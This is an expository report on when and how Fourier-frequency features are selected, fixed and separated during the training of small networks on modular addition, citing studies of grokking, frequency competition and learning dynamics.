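# When features form, settle and separate during the training of small transformers on algorithmic tasks

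## The small models, the task and what counts as a feature

A neural network starts from random weights and acquires its internal structure during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out, have mostly studied this structure after training. A smaller body of work covers when a network first represents some property of its input, when that representation stops changing, and why two training runs of the same network can end with different representations. Much of the detailed evidence comes from very small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on arithmetic with exact answers. Addition modulo a prime number has become the standard task.

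### The task and the standard model

Addition modulo p works like a clock with p hours. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and a sum that reaches p starts again at 0, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. There are only p² pairs of inputs, so a researcher can test a network on all of them.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the setup that much later work reuses. It sets p = 113 and gives the network three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers. One attention layer with four heads then moves information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of 512 simple units called neurons, transforms the result. A final matrix produces 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer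 is the one with the highest score. Before training, the tokens carry no numerical meaning, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90. The network has to learn any order among the numbers from the sums.

The network trains on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same modulus and split, gives the counts as about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing. The optimiser, AdamW, updates the weights 40,000 times, using all the training pairs each time, so each step is also one epoch (one pass through the training data). AdamW also applies weight decay, which here shrinks every weight by a thousandth of its size at each step (a weight decay of 1 times a learning rate of 0.001). If only weight decay acts on a weight, the weight loses half its size in about 700 steps. Training therefore continually disfavours solutions that need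 large weights.

A run is one training of a model from start to finish. Its seed, the number that initializes the random number generator, determines the initial weights and usually also which pairs go into the training set and their order. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run. The models are small enough that researchers can save hundreds of checkpoints and analyse each as if it were a finished network.

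### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on part of an operation table and tested them on the rest. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of the table in the training set. The network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there approached 100% only after nearly a million. They used the term grokking for generalisation that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the delay as the time to generalise divided by the time to fit the training set, which is roughly a thousand here.

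Power and colleagues made this example deliberately extreme by training without weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. Of the training methods they compared, weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others. The size of the training set also matters. When 25 to 30% of the table for composing permutations of five objects was available for training, a 1% decrease in the training data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%.

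In the standard setup the gap is smaller. Nanda and colleagues trained networks from five random seeds. All five had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, while test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs, with the exact time differing by seed. The gap disappeared when the training set contained 60% or more of the pairs, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

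That last result does not hold for every network. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained grokking in a two-layer fully connected network under plain gradient descent with no regularisation, and the modulus did not need to be prime. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it outside neural networks, in Gaussian processes and linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and could eliminate it on algorithmic data. Generalisation does not always last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a later "anti-grokking" phase in which generalisation breaks down, and examines this phase in the same one-layer model with p = 113.

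All of this concerns accuracy, which one can measure without looking inside the network. To see what changes inside while test accuracy is still flat, Nanda and colleagues built progress measures, which are quantities computed from the network's internals. To build them, they first had to know what the trained network computes.

### Addition as rotation

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines the circle of frequency k by placing each of the p tokens, t, at the point (cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)), which is kt/p of a full turn from token 0. With k = 1, the tokens stand in their usual order, like the hours on a clock face. With a larger k, each step from t to t + 1 covers k times the angle it covers when k = 1, so the sequence winds around the circle k times before it closes. Frequency p − k gives the mirror image of frequency k, because the cosine stays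 the same and the sine only changes sign, so the two count as one circle. For p = 113, that leaves 56 different circles.

With p = 7 and k = 2, token t sits at 2t/7 of a turn, ignoring full turns. Token 3 is at 6/7, and token 5 is at 10/7, which is equivalent to 3/7. Adding the two angles gives 9/7, or 2/7 after removing a full turn, and the token at 2/7 is 1. This gives 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7 without computing 8 and then subtracting 7.

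| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the circle, in sevenths of a turn | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Score as the answer to 3 + 5 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

The last row is the cosine of the angle between each token's place and 2/7. A network can compute such scores from sines and cosines, without storing the angle itself as a number. With w = 2πk/p, the procedure that Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication runs as follows.

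1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the MLP combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output matrices compare the result with every candidate answer c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

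4. The logit of c is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

The third step doesn't need to multiply activations again, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c and can be stored in the weights. The result is 1 when c equals a + b modulo p and smaller for every other c.

The fourth step is there because one circle separates the answers badly. Among seven tokens the runner-up scores 0.62, a comfortable distance from 1. Among 113 tokens the nearest neighbour on the circle scores 0.998. For frequency 14 that neighbour is the answer that is wrong by 8, and the answer that is wrong by 16 still scores 0.994. Frequency 35 gives −0.990 for an error of 8, which removes the first rival, but 0.961 for an error of 16. Frequency 52 gives −0.65 there. Adding the waves leaves one clear peak at the correct answer. Ding and colleagues saw the same need from the other side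 when they stripped trained networks down to a few circles: one circle could not do the task, two still left a considerable loss, and three brought the loss near zero. (The loss is the error that training minimises.)

### Evidence that trained networks do this

Nanda and colleagues checked the account on one trained network in detail. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers indexed by the tokens into waves of different frequencies. The embedding had substantial weight at only six of the 56 frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are the network's key frequencies. The combined matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along those ten directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b))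 explain 93 to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. Most individual neurons also specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, waves of a single frequency and their products explain more than 85% of the variance.

Good fits show that the waves are present, but not that the network depends on them. To test that, Nanda and colleagues used ablations, deleting or replacing a component and measuring the effect on the loss. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key-frequency components lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was residue. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas raised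 the loss by 3% and did not change which answers the network got right.

They repeated the main checks on four more seeds. Each network used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies, but the frequencies differed between runs. One run ended with 40, 44 and 53, and another with 17, 32, 42 and 51.

The weakest part of the account is the second step. As Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out, Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, and left open how the MLP gets from one to the other. Yip and colleagues worked on a variant in which attention is constant, so that the network can only average the two embedded points. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, at the angle w(a+b)/2 or directly opposite, and shrinks to nothing when the points face each other. (Zhong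 and colleagues had named this the "pizza" algorithm in 2023, in contrast to the "clock" of Nanda and colleagues.) The MLP then has to double the angle. Each of its neurons outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged, an operation called ReLU, and Yip and colleagues showed that a group of such neurons with evenly spread phases φ approximates an integral that does the doubling:

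$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. The right-hand side is the cosine from step three, so the pizza network computes the same kind of score in a different way.

Later work narrows the difference further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined networks with both kinds of attention and found that first-layer neurons simply add a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, in "clock" and "pizza" models alike. They conclude that the pure clock form is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both types as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem,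 a method of recovering a number from several remainders. It would therefore be risky to try to date when the products in step two appear. Frequency is a safer feature to track, because all these accounts sort neurons by it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, find the same in two-layer fully connected networks, where each neuron's input and output weights follow cosine curves of one shared frequency after training.

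### The feature and its signal

A feature here is a direction or small subspace of a network's activation space that represents one property of the input. In modular addition, a feature is usually a plane that represents one frequency, with one direction for the cosine and one for the sine.

Ding and colleagues measure the strength of such a feature directly from the embedding. Let E_n be the embedding vector of token n. The Fourier coefficient of frequency k is

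$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{p-1} e^{-2\pi i k n/p}\, E_n$$

and the Fourier signal is its squared norm, the sum of the squared sizes of its entries. Each of the 128 coordinates of the embedding gives a list of p numbers, one per token, and the matching entry of F_k measures how strongly that list oscillates at frequency k. The real and imaginary parts of F_k span the plane in which the circle lies. If the embedding were exactly the seven-token circle above, with radius 1, the signal would be 24.5 at frequency 2 and zero at frequencies 1 and 3. A random embedding has roughly similar signals at all frequencies. In the networks of Ding and colleagues, which have an embedding and an MLP but no attention, three to five circles survive training and the signals of the others decay almost to zero.

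One Fourier transform per checkpoint yields a curve over training for every candidate feature, 56 curves for p = 113. The task suits questions of timing because the candidates are known before training starts, and frequency 14 refers to the same feature at every checkpoint and in every run. In language models, researchers have to learn a list of features from the activations, often with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a few entries from a large dictionary). As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a feature found this way at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another.

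Knowing which features to look for can mislead researchers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that Fourier features can represent modular addition, but this doesn't mean training must discover them. A Fourier transform will also split any embedding, even a random one, into frequencies, so a nonzero signal at some frequency in an early checkpoint is not evidence that the network uses that frequency yet.

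The choice of list can even change when a feature appears to form. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 60 two-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime are all powers of a single number, so multiplying them amounts to adding exponents. The waves that suit the task are therefore ordinary Fourier waves when the answers are listed by exponent, but look scrambled when the answers are listed by size. Sivasankar analyzed the same activations at each checkpoint in both orders and in random ones, and recorded when enough neurons shared the same strongest frequency to pass a fixed threshold. The exponent order passed first in all 60 networks. Part of that lead came from a higher starting level, but when every order had to rise by the same amount, the exponent order still came first in at least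 16 of 20 networks for each prime. The paper replaces an earlier version whose causal and predictive claims Sivasankar withdrew, but this comparison does not depend on those claims. For addition, the suitable order is ordinary numerical order. On a task whose structure is less well understood, a late date of formation may only mean that the researcher looked in the wrong coordinates.

### Commitment, crystallising and divergence

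The literature has no agreed terms for the events in a feature's history. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which follows features through seven checkpoints of two language models, uses the term "life events". *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) sorts features into emerging, persistent and vanishing ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* writes of formation, consolidation and drift. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, a post on small models, describes attention patterns that "crystallize" late in training. This report uses the working definitions below because they can be tested on saved checkpoints.

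Commitment is the point in a run after which continuing or repeating training no longer changes which features the run ends with. To find it, researchers can restart training several times from the same checkpoint with some disturbance, such as a new data order or a little added noise, and check whether the final features have the same frequencies each time. A claim about commitment has to specify the disturbance, because in the standard setup every step uses the whole training set and nothing random happens after the start. Without a disturbance, every repeat would end in the same place, and the run would count as committed from step 0.

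A feature crystallises when both what it responds to and the direction that carries it stay nearly constant over later checkpoints. The first condition can hold without the second. For example, the plane that carries frequency 14 may keep turning within the 128-dimensional embedding space. "Nearly constant" has to be defined by a tolerance, and the spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely the event can be dated. Sivasankar, for instance, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

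Two runs diverge when they end with different features, as the runs from Nanda and colleagues' five seeds did. Features within a single run diverge, or split, when they start out shared or interchangeable and then become distinct. For example, neurons that at first respond to the same mixture of frequencies may come to respond to one frequency each.

These dates can differ. A run may be committed to a frequency while its signal is still small and its plane is still moving. A signal that has held steady for thousands of steps may still decay later, in which case the feature that looked crystallised is not part of the final set.

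## How a training run settles on its features

The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different seeds ended with different key frequencies. *Context Staircase* (2026) found that the frequency that best matched the final embedding varied over ten seeds even when the dataset, architecture and settings were fixed. Each run drops most of the available frequencies during training, and different runs drop different ones. The main experiments and proofs on how this happens use MLPs, which have no attention layer, so it is uncertain how much of the explanation applies to transformers.

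### Why every frequency is there at the start

A list of random numbers contains waves of every frequency in roughly equal amounts. Ding and colleagues used p = 59, which gives 29 circles, one for each frequency, and drew every entry of a 128-dimensional embedding from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of the 128 coordinates then adds 59 on average to the signal of every frequency, for a total of about 7,550. A frequency's total typically deviates from that average by about 9% (1/√128), so the strongest of the 29 usually starts about a fifth above the average.

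The starting embedding also contains complete circles. A circle of frequency k requires one direction along which the tokens' positions follow the cosine and another along which they follow the sine. Each direction has to satisfy 59 equations, one per token, and has 128 free components, so a solution almost certainly exists for every frequency. Ding and colleagues checked this by freezing the random embedding and training only the MLP. The test loss was much lower when the embedding had more dimensions than there were tokens.

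Weight decay removes most of these candidates. Ding and colleagues use a default weight decay of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, which together shrink every weight by 0.5% per step. Without other updates, a weight halves in about 140 steps, and a Fourier signal, which is a squared quantity, halves in about 70. Training lasts 30,000 steps, so a circle survives only if the loss gradient keeps rebuilding it. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise. The number of survivors fell gradually as weight decay rose from zero. It increased with the modulus and with the embedding dimension, which Ding and colleagues compare to the resources that limit how many species an ecosystem can support.

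### What predicts survival

The network in these experiments concatenates the embeddings of a and b and passes them through an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. It trains on 80% of the pairs. Three to five circles remain after training.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the initialisation favours some frequencies. They fixed one random embedding, trained 50 networks from it, each with new MLP weights and a new data split, and recorded how often each frequency survived. They repeated this for ten embeddings. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85, so the initial signal accounts for about 72% of the variation in survival rates. This is a weaker claim than predicting 72% of individual outcomes. Frequencies with a strong initial signal still failed to survive in some runs, and a single embedding led to different final sets of frequencies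 depending on the MLP weights and the data split.

To test whether the signal causes survival or only correlates with it, they enlarged or shrank one frequency in the starting embedding, left the others alone, and trained as usual. A frequency well above the rest survived in nearly 100% of runs, and one well below the rest rarely did. In a more extreme version, they built embeddings with only two sizeable frequencies and set the signals of the others to one millionth. The larger of the two always survived, and the smaller survived more often the closer it was in size to the larger.

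Even so, some runs revived frequencies that had started near zero. In a further set of experiments, Ding and colleagues trained a network normally and noted its two strongest final circles. They then trained it again from the same starting embedding, but with all except one or two frequencies deleted. When they kept only the strongest circle's frequency, the network rebuilt some of the deleted ones and ended with four. When they kept the two strongest, it solved the task using just those two, reached a loss of about 0.0000001, and got to a low loss faster than the original run. When they kept two random frequencies instead, at least three circles survived. A strong initial signal therefore helps a frequency but isn't necessary, and some pairs suit a given starting network better than others.

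Weight decay shrinks every signal at first, and the signals that shrink least in the first few steps are more likely to survive. A linear classifier using only the signal and its rate of change at step 4 separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, a rule that always predicts that a frequency won't survive is right 83 to 90% of the time. The classifier beats that rule only if non-survivors made up less than 83.8% of its data, and the paper doesn't give their share. The interventions are much better evidence that the start matters.

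The frequencies also affect one another. Ding and colleagues first tried to describe this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey and which contain products of two populations. The fit was nearly perfect, but it had so many free coefficients that trajectories computed from it soon became unstable. A linear equation worked better:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

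Here x_i is the signal of frequency i. A positive A_ij means that frequency i tends to grow when frequency j is strong, which they call collaboration, and a negative A_ij means competition. They found both kinds of pairs. The equation still tracked the signals when they fitted it with Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. They fitted it only to the first 1,000 steps. The gradient that reaches the embedding peaks near step 100 and is close to zero by step 1,000, after which weight decay causes most of the change.

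The equation summarizes a completed run, because its coefficients come from the trajectory it describes. A nonzero A_ij also doesn't prove that removing frequency j would change what happens to frequency i. (Similar features can repel each other for separate reasons, which concern how features separate within a run.) Still, the equation's form is consistent with the revivals, because the constant b_i and the terms from other frequencies can raise a signal from zero.

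### How one frequency takes over a neuron

He et al. studied selection one neuron at a time, in a setting simple enough for proofs. Their network has a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, p = 23, and no trained embedding. Each neuron has one input weight per number and one output weight per possible answer, so a Fourier transform can split each set of 23 weights into 11 frequencies. In their main experiments, they train on all the pairs, without a test set.

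Four numbers describe each frequency in each neuron. The wave in the input weights has a magnitude α and a phase φ, where the phase says how far the wave has shifted. The wave in the output weights has a magnitude β and a phase ψ. The proofs use neurons that square their input. If a neuron receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ), the square contains the term cos(w(a+b)+2φ). Multiplying this by the output wave cos(wc+ψ) for answer c produces a term proportional to

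$$\cos(w(a+b-c) + 2\varphi - \psi)$$

If 2φ − ψ is zero, this term is largest at the correct answer. If it is half a turn, the term is smallest there and the neuron pushes the network towards wrong answers. He et al. call D = 2φ − ψ the phase misalignment. In their trained ReLU networks, D is almost exactly zero in every neuron.

While all the weights are still small, the four numbers for one frequency in one neuron approximately follow these equations:

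$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

The magnitudes grow fastest when D is zero and shrink when D is more than a quarter turn from zero. From the usual starting point, where α and β have the same size, D moves towards zero, and does so faster when the magnitudes are larger. Alignment and growth therefore speed each other up. The equations for one frequency don't involve any other frequency, so at this stage the frequencies compete only in how fast they grow.

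A small lead is enough because the growth accelerates. Once D is zero, both cosines equal 1. The quantity α² − 2β² then stays constant, so as the magnitudes grow, α approaches √2 times β. With α = √2β, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ². Writing x = 2pβ turns this into

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2, \qquad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - x_0 t}$$

Suppose that two well-aligned frequencies in the same neuron start at 0.12 and 0.10.

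| Time t | Frequency starting at 0.12 | Frequency starting at 0.10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 6.0 |

Under ordinary exponential growth, where the rate is proportional to x rather than x², the ratio would have stayed at 1.2. The formula diverges for the first frequency at t = 8.33, but the equations hold only while the weights are small, and in a real network the weights grow too large before then.

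He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same small magnitude, then with high probability the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. This takes time at most of order log p / (pκ), where κ is the starting magnitude. The proof assumes squaring neurons, training on all pairs, and a continuous version of gradient descent without weight decay. For frequencies that start with different magnitudes, the evidence comes from experiments in which a larger and better-aligned start led to a larger magnitude after 10,000 steps. With ReLU, a neuron that starts with a single frequency k mostly keeps it, but develops small components at multiples of k such as 3k and 5k.

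This explains why each neuron ends with one frequency, but not why a network ends with only a few. In this network all 11 survive, as one would expect if the frequencies compete separately in each of the 512 neurons. If every frequency had an equal chance in every neuron, each would take over about 47 neurons, and the chance that a given frequency took none would be less than one in 10²⁰. Keeping all 11 also reduces the loss. When He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons and equal magnitudes, the average loss was 0.60 with two frequencies, 0.03 with four, and practically zero with all 11. The narrowing that Ding's group observed must have another cause. One candidate is their trained embedding, which all neurons share and in which weight decay acts on every circle the network keeps.

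### The three stages of grokking in this account

To produce grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. They divide the run into three stages according to whether the loss or weight decay drives the change. (Nanda and colleagues divide training in a similar way.)

In the first stage, the loss dominates and the weights grow while the network memorises the training pairs. Test accuracy reaches about 70% without real generalisation, because the network adds its two inputs and so can't distinguish (a, b) from (b, a), and about three quarters of the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set. It fails completely on the other test pairs. By about step 1,000, the network has fitted the training pairs that appear in both orders, while its accuracy on those that appear in only one order has dropped to zero. It memorises those later.

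By the end of this stage, at step 2,200, most of the neurons that He and colleagues show already have one dominant frequency, with the others present as noise. In the second stage, both forces are active. The dominant frequency keeps growing, weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply. From about step 10,000, the gradient of the loss has almost vanished, and weight decay alone slowly removes the remaining noise as test accuracy approaches 100%.

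On this account, one frequency in a neuron grows stronger than the others during memorisation, before the network can handle pairs it hasn't seen. But the equations leave out weight decay and the difference between training and test data, so the evidence linking the proof to the three stages is that the measured curves resemble the theory.

### Features learned one after another

Neurons stop developing independently when some become large enough to change the network's output. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) describes what happens from that point on in two-layer networks with very small starting weights. In these networks, the loss often falls in sudden drops separated by long flat stretches.

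They sort neurons into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones. The error that the active neurons leave is the residual r. For each dormant neuron they define a utility, the average over all inputs x of the product of the neuron's output f and the residual:

$$U = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\langle f(x),\, r(x)\rangle\right]$$

A neuron has high utility if its output points in the direction that would correct the remaining error. While the loss is flat, the dormant neurons change direction quickly, which increases their utility, but grow slowly in size. The first one to pass a size threshold becomes active and the loss drops. The active neurons then readjust together, which leaves a new error to correct, and the process repeats. For squaring neurons, the utility a neuron must accumulate before it becomes active grows with the inverse of its starting size, the same pattern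 as in x' = x².

In this picture, features influence one another. Once the active neurons have corrected one part of the error, a dormant neuron can't reduce the error further by correcting that part again, so the next feature tends to be different. A feature can also be lost, because an active neuron can become dormant again during a readjustment.

The theory of Kunin and colleagues predicts that a network trained on modular addition learns frequencies in decreasing order of the size of their coefficients. This fixes an order only when the coefficients differ in size in the data. With the usual coding, in which each number has its own input and output unit, they are all the same size, so the order depends on the random starting weights. The theory is also an approximation, and Kunin and colleagues prove that it becomes exact for only one simple type of network, which is linear and doesn't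 perform modular addition.

### How late the outcome can still change

These results don't establish when a run is committed. Without a disturbance, a standard run counts as committed from step 0, but a researcher who knows only its starting embedding can only estimate the probability of each outcome. The practical question is how large a disturbance a run can undergo at a given step and still end with the same features.

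Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, developed a test for when a training run settles, using image classifiers. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random data orders and image distortions. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error rose by less than two percentage points, they counted the network as stable from step k on.

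A small network for handwritten digits was stable from the start. ResNet-20, a network for small colour images, became stable after 2,000 of 63,000 steps, or 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 after about 20%. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could also produce this pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-20 and one other network, training every copy for the full number of steps, and got indistinguishable results.

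A version for features would compare frequencies instead of weights:

1. Save the full state of the run at step s, including the optimiser's running averages.
2. Make several copies and disturb each one differently.
3. Train all the copies for the same number of further steps.
4. Compare their final key frequencies, using runs from unrelated seeds as a baseline. Two random sets of five out of 56 frequencies share 0.45 frequencies on average.
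5. Repeat for other values of s, and find the step after which the copies always agree.

The two frequencies in the table above illustrate what such a test might find. Suppose a disturbance adds 0.03 to the weaker one. At t = 0 this raises it from 0.10 to 0.13, ahead of the other at 0.12, and it comes to dominate the neuron. From about t = 1.7 on, the gap is larger than 0.03, so the same disturbance no longer changes the result. Both frequencies are still small then, at about 0.15 and 0.12. In this example the neuron is committed long before its feature is large enough to stand out, although a larger disturbance could still change the result after t = 1.7.

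Real runs can be sensitive to far smaller disturbances. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10 and other small tasks. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Running on four processor threads instead of one changes only that order. Ootani trained with each of 300 seeds both ways, using the same starting weights, data split and batch order for both runs. A run counted as a success if its accuracy on unseen examples ever reached 70%.

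Moving from one thread to four flipped the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. One seed's best accuracy fell from 80% to 0, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. The total number of successes hardly changed, from 74 to 81. Switching between a processor and a graphics card flipped 19 of 100 seeds, and the totals were again almost the same (86 and 85). Sixteen threads gave exactly the same results as four, which confirms that the order of addition caused the differences in the first comparison.

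This is in effect a branching test from step 0 with about the smallest possible disturbance. It shows that the success rate can be predictable even when the result of a single run isn't. It also shows how easily small samples mislead. In some early runs, changing the number of threads seemed to lower the success rate from 95% to 55%, but the effect vanished once Ootani compared enough paired seeds. The disturbance changed whether a run generalised, but the study didn't compare which frequencies the successful runs learned. All its seeds began from the same weights, pretrained on ordinary text, and the embedding of this very narrow network never formed a clear Fourier circle.

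The order of the data has a larger effect, and may override the starting weights altogether. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on addition modulo 9,973, showing the examples in the same order in every pass. In the networks that generalised, the structure of that order determined the main frequency, which was the same for every seed tested despite the different starting weights. This is a preprint by an independent researcher, and the setting is unusual. The network saw only 0.3% of the pairs and never generalised with ordinary shuffling, so the shuffled runs provided no frequencies for comparison.

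The training method also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules at p = 31, and one alternative rule produced a network that relied on more frequencies than the reference network did. A strong initial signal is therefore an advantage under a particular training procedure, and another may favour other frequencies.

### The same tests in transformers

There is good evidence that transformers also narrow down their frequencies, and more strongly than many MLPs do. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that about four of the 48 possible frequencies hold 90% of the Fourier power in the transformer's embedding, while an MLP without an embedding spreads its weights over most of the 48. Raising the MLP's weight decay to match the transformer's made it grok at step 2,300 instead of step 10,100 but didn't make its weights concentrate in the same way. The paper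 attributes the difference in concentration to the architecture.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) provides similar evidence. Five frequencies hold 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embedding, compared with about 75% in two MLPs that also have embeddings. The comparison uses a single seed, but it suggests that a shared embedding doesn't fully explain the narrowing. These differences are a reason to be cautious about applying the equations from He's group to transformers, because the equations describe a type of network that doesn't narrow its frequencies.

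The experiments on selection do not seem to have been repeated in transformers. Nobody appears to have enlarged or shrunk one frequency in a transformer's starting embedding and measured how often it survived across many seeds, or branched a transformer during training and compared the final frequencies. Such a study looks feasible, because *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) already branches transformers from saved states, restoring the weights, optimiser state and random-number generator exactly enough to reproduce the next update. It does this after grokking, when the choice of frequencies is presumably long over, to find out why accuracy later collapses.

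Some of the data for a first check already exist. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) uses a public series of 500 checkpoints from a one-layer transformer with p = 113, saved every 100 epochs starting at epoch 0. The first checkpoint would show whether the model's five key frequencies were already among the strongest of the 56 before training. But one run isn't enough to estimate a survival rate, and Ding's group needed 500 runs for theirs.

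## How features separate from one another within one run

Selection determines which frequencies a run keeps. It doesn't determine how the network divides them among its directions, neurons and attention heads, and that division also takes shape during training. Researchers use the word "splitting" for at least three different events:

- A representation branches. Two inputs or properties share a direction at first, and later each has its own.
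- Units specialise. Several neurons or attention heads do the same job at first, and later do different ones.
- A mixture narrows. A neuron responds to many frequencies at first, and later to only one.

These events look different across checkpoints. Branching raises the number of dimensions that a layer's activations span. Specialising can leave that number unchanged, because the layer as a whole may still carry the same information. Narrowing is visible in a single neuron's Fourier spectrum, and the equations of He and colleagues for competition between frequencies already describe it. Using a sparse autoencoder with a larger dictionary can also make a feature appear to split when nothing in the network has changed. The theories below therefore concern branching and specialising.

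### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives the oldest exact account of branching. It covers deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently because the update to each layer depends on the current weights of the other layers.

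They decompose the correlation between inputs and correct outputs into components. Each component links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and has a strength s. Let u be the amount of a component that the network has learned. It starts at a small value ε and follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. The time until u is within ε of s is approximately

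$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

A component that is twice as strong therefore takes a little over half as long.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses this to explain why networks, like children, tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones. One of its examples has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A version with six properties is easy to work out by hand. Both animals can move and both plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

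When each item has its own input unit, the data have four components. Two have strength √3 (about 1.73) and represent what the animals share and what the plants share. The other two have strength 1 and represent the differences between canary and salmon and between oak and rose. If every component starts at 0.001, the formula gives 4.3τ for the broad components and 6.9τ for the fine ones.

The theory also gives each item's position in the hidden layer, so one can calculate how far apart two items are while the network learns.

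| Time, in units of τ | Broad components learned | Fine components learned | Distance from canary to oak | Distance from canary to salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 1.57 | 1.22 |
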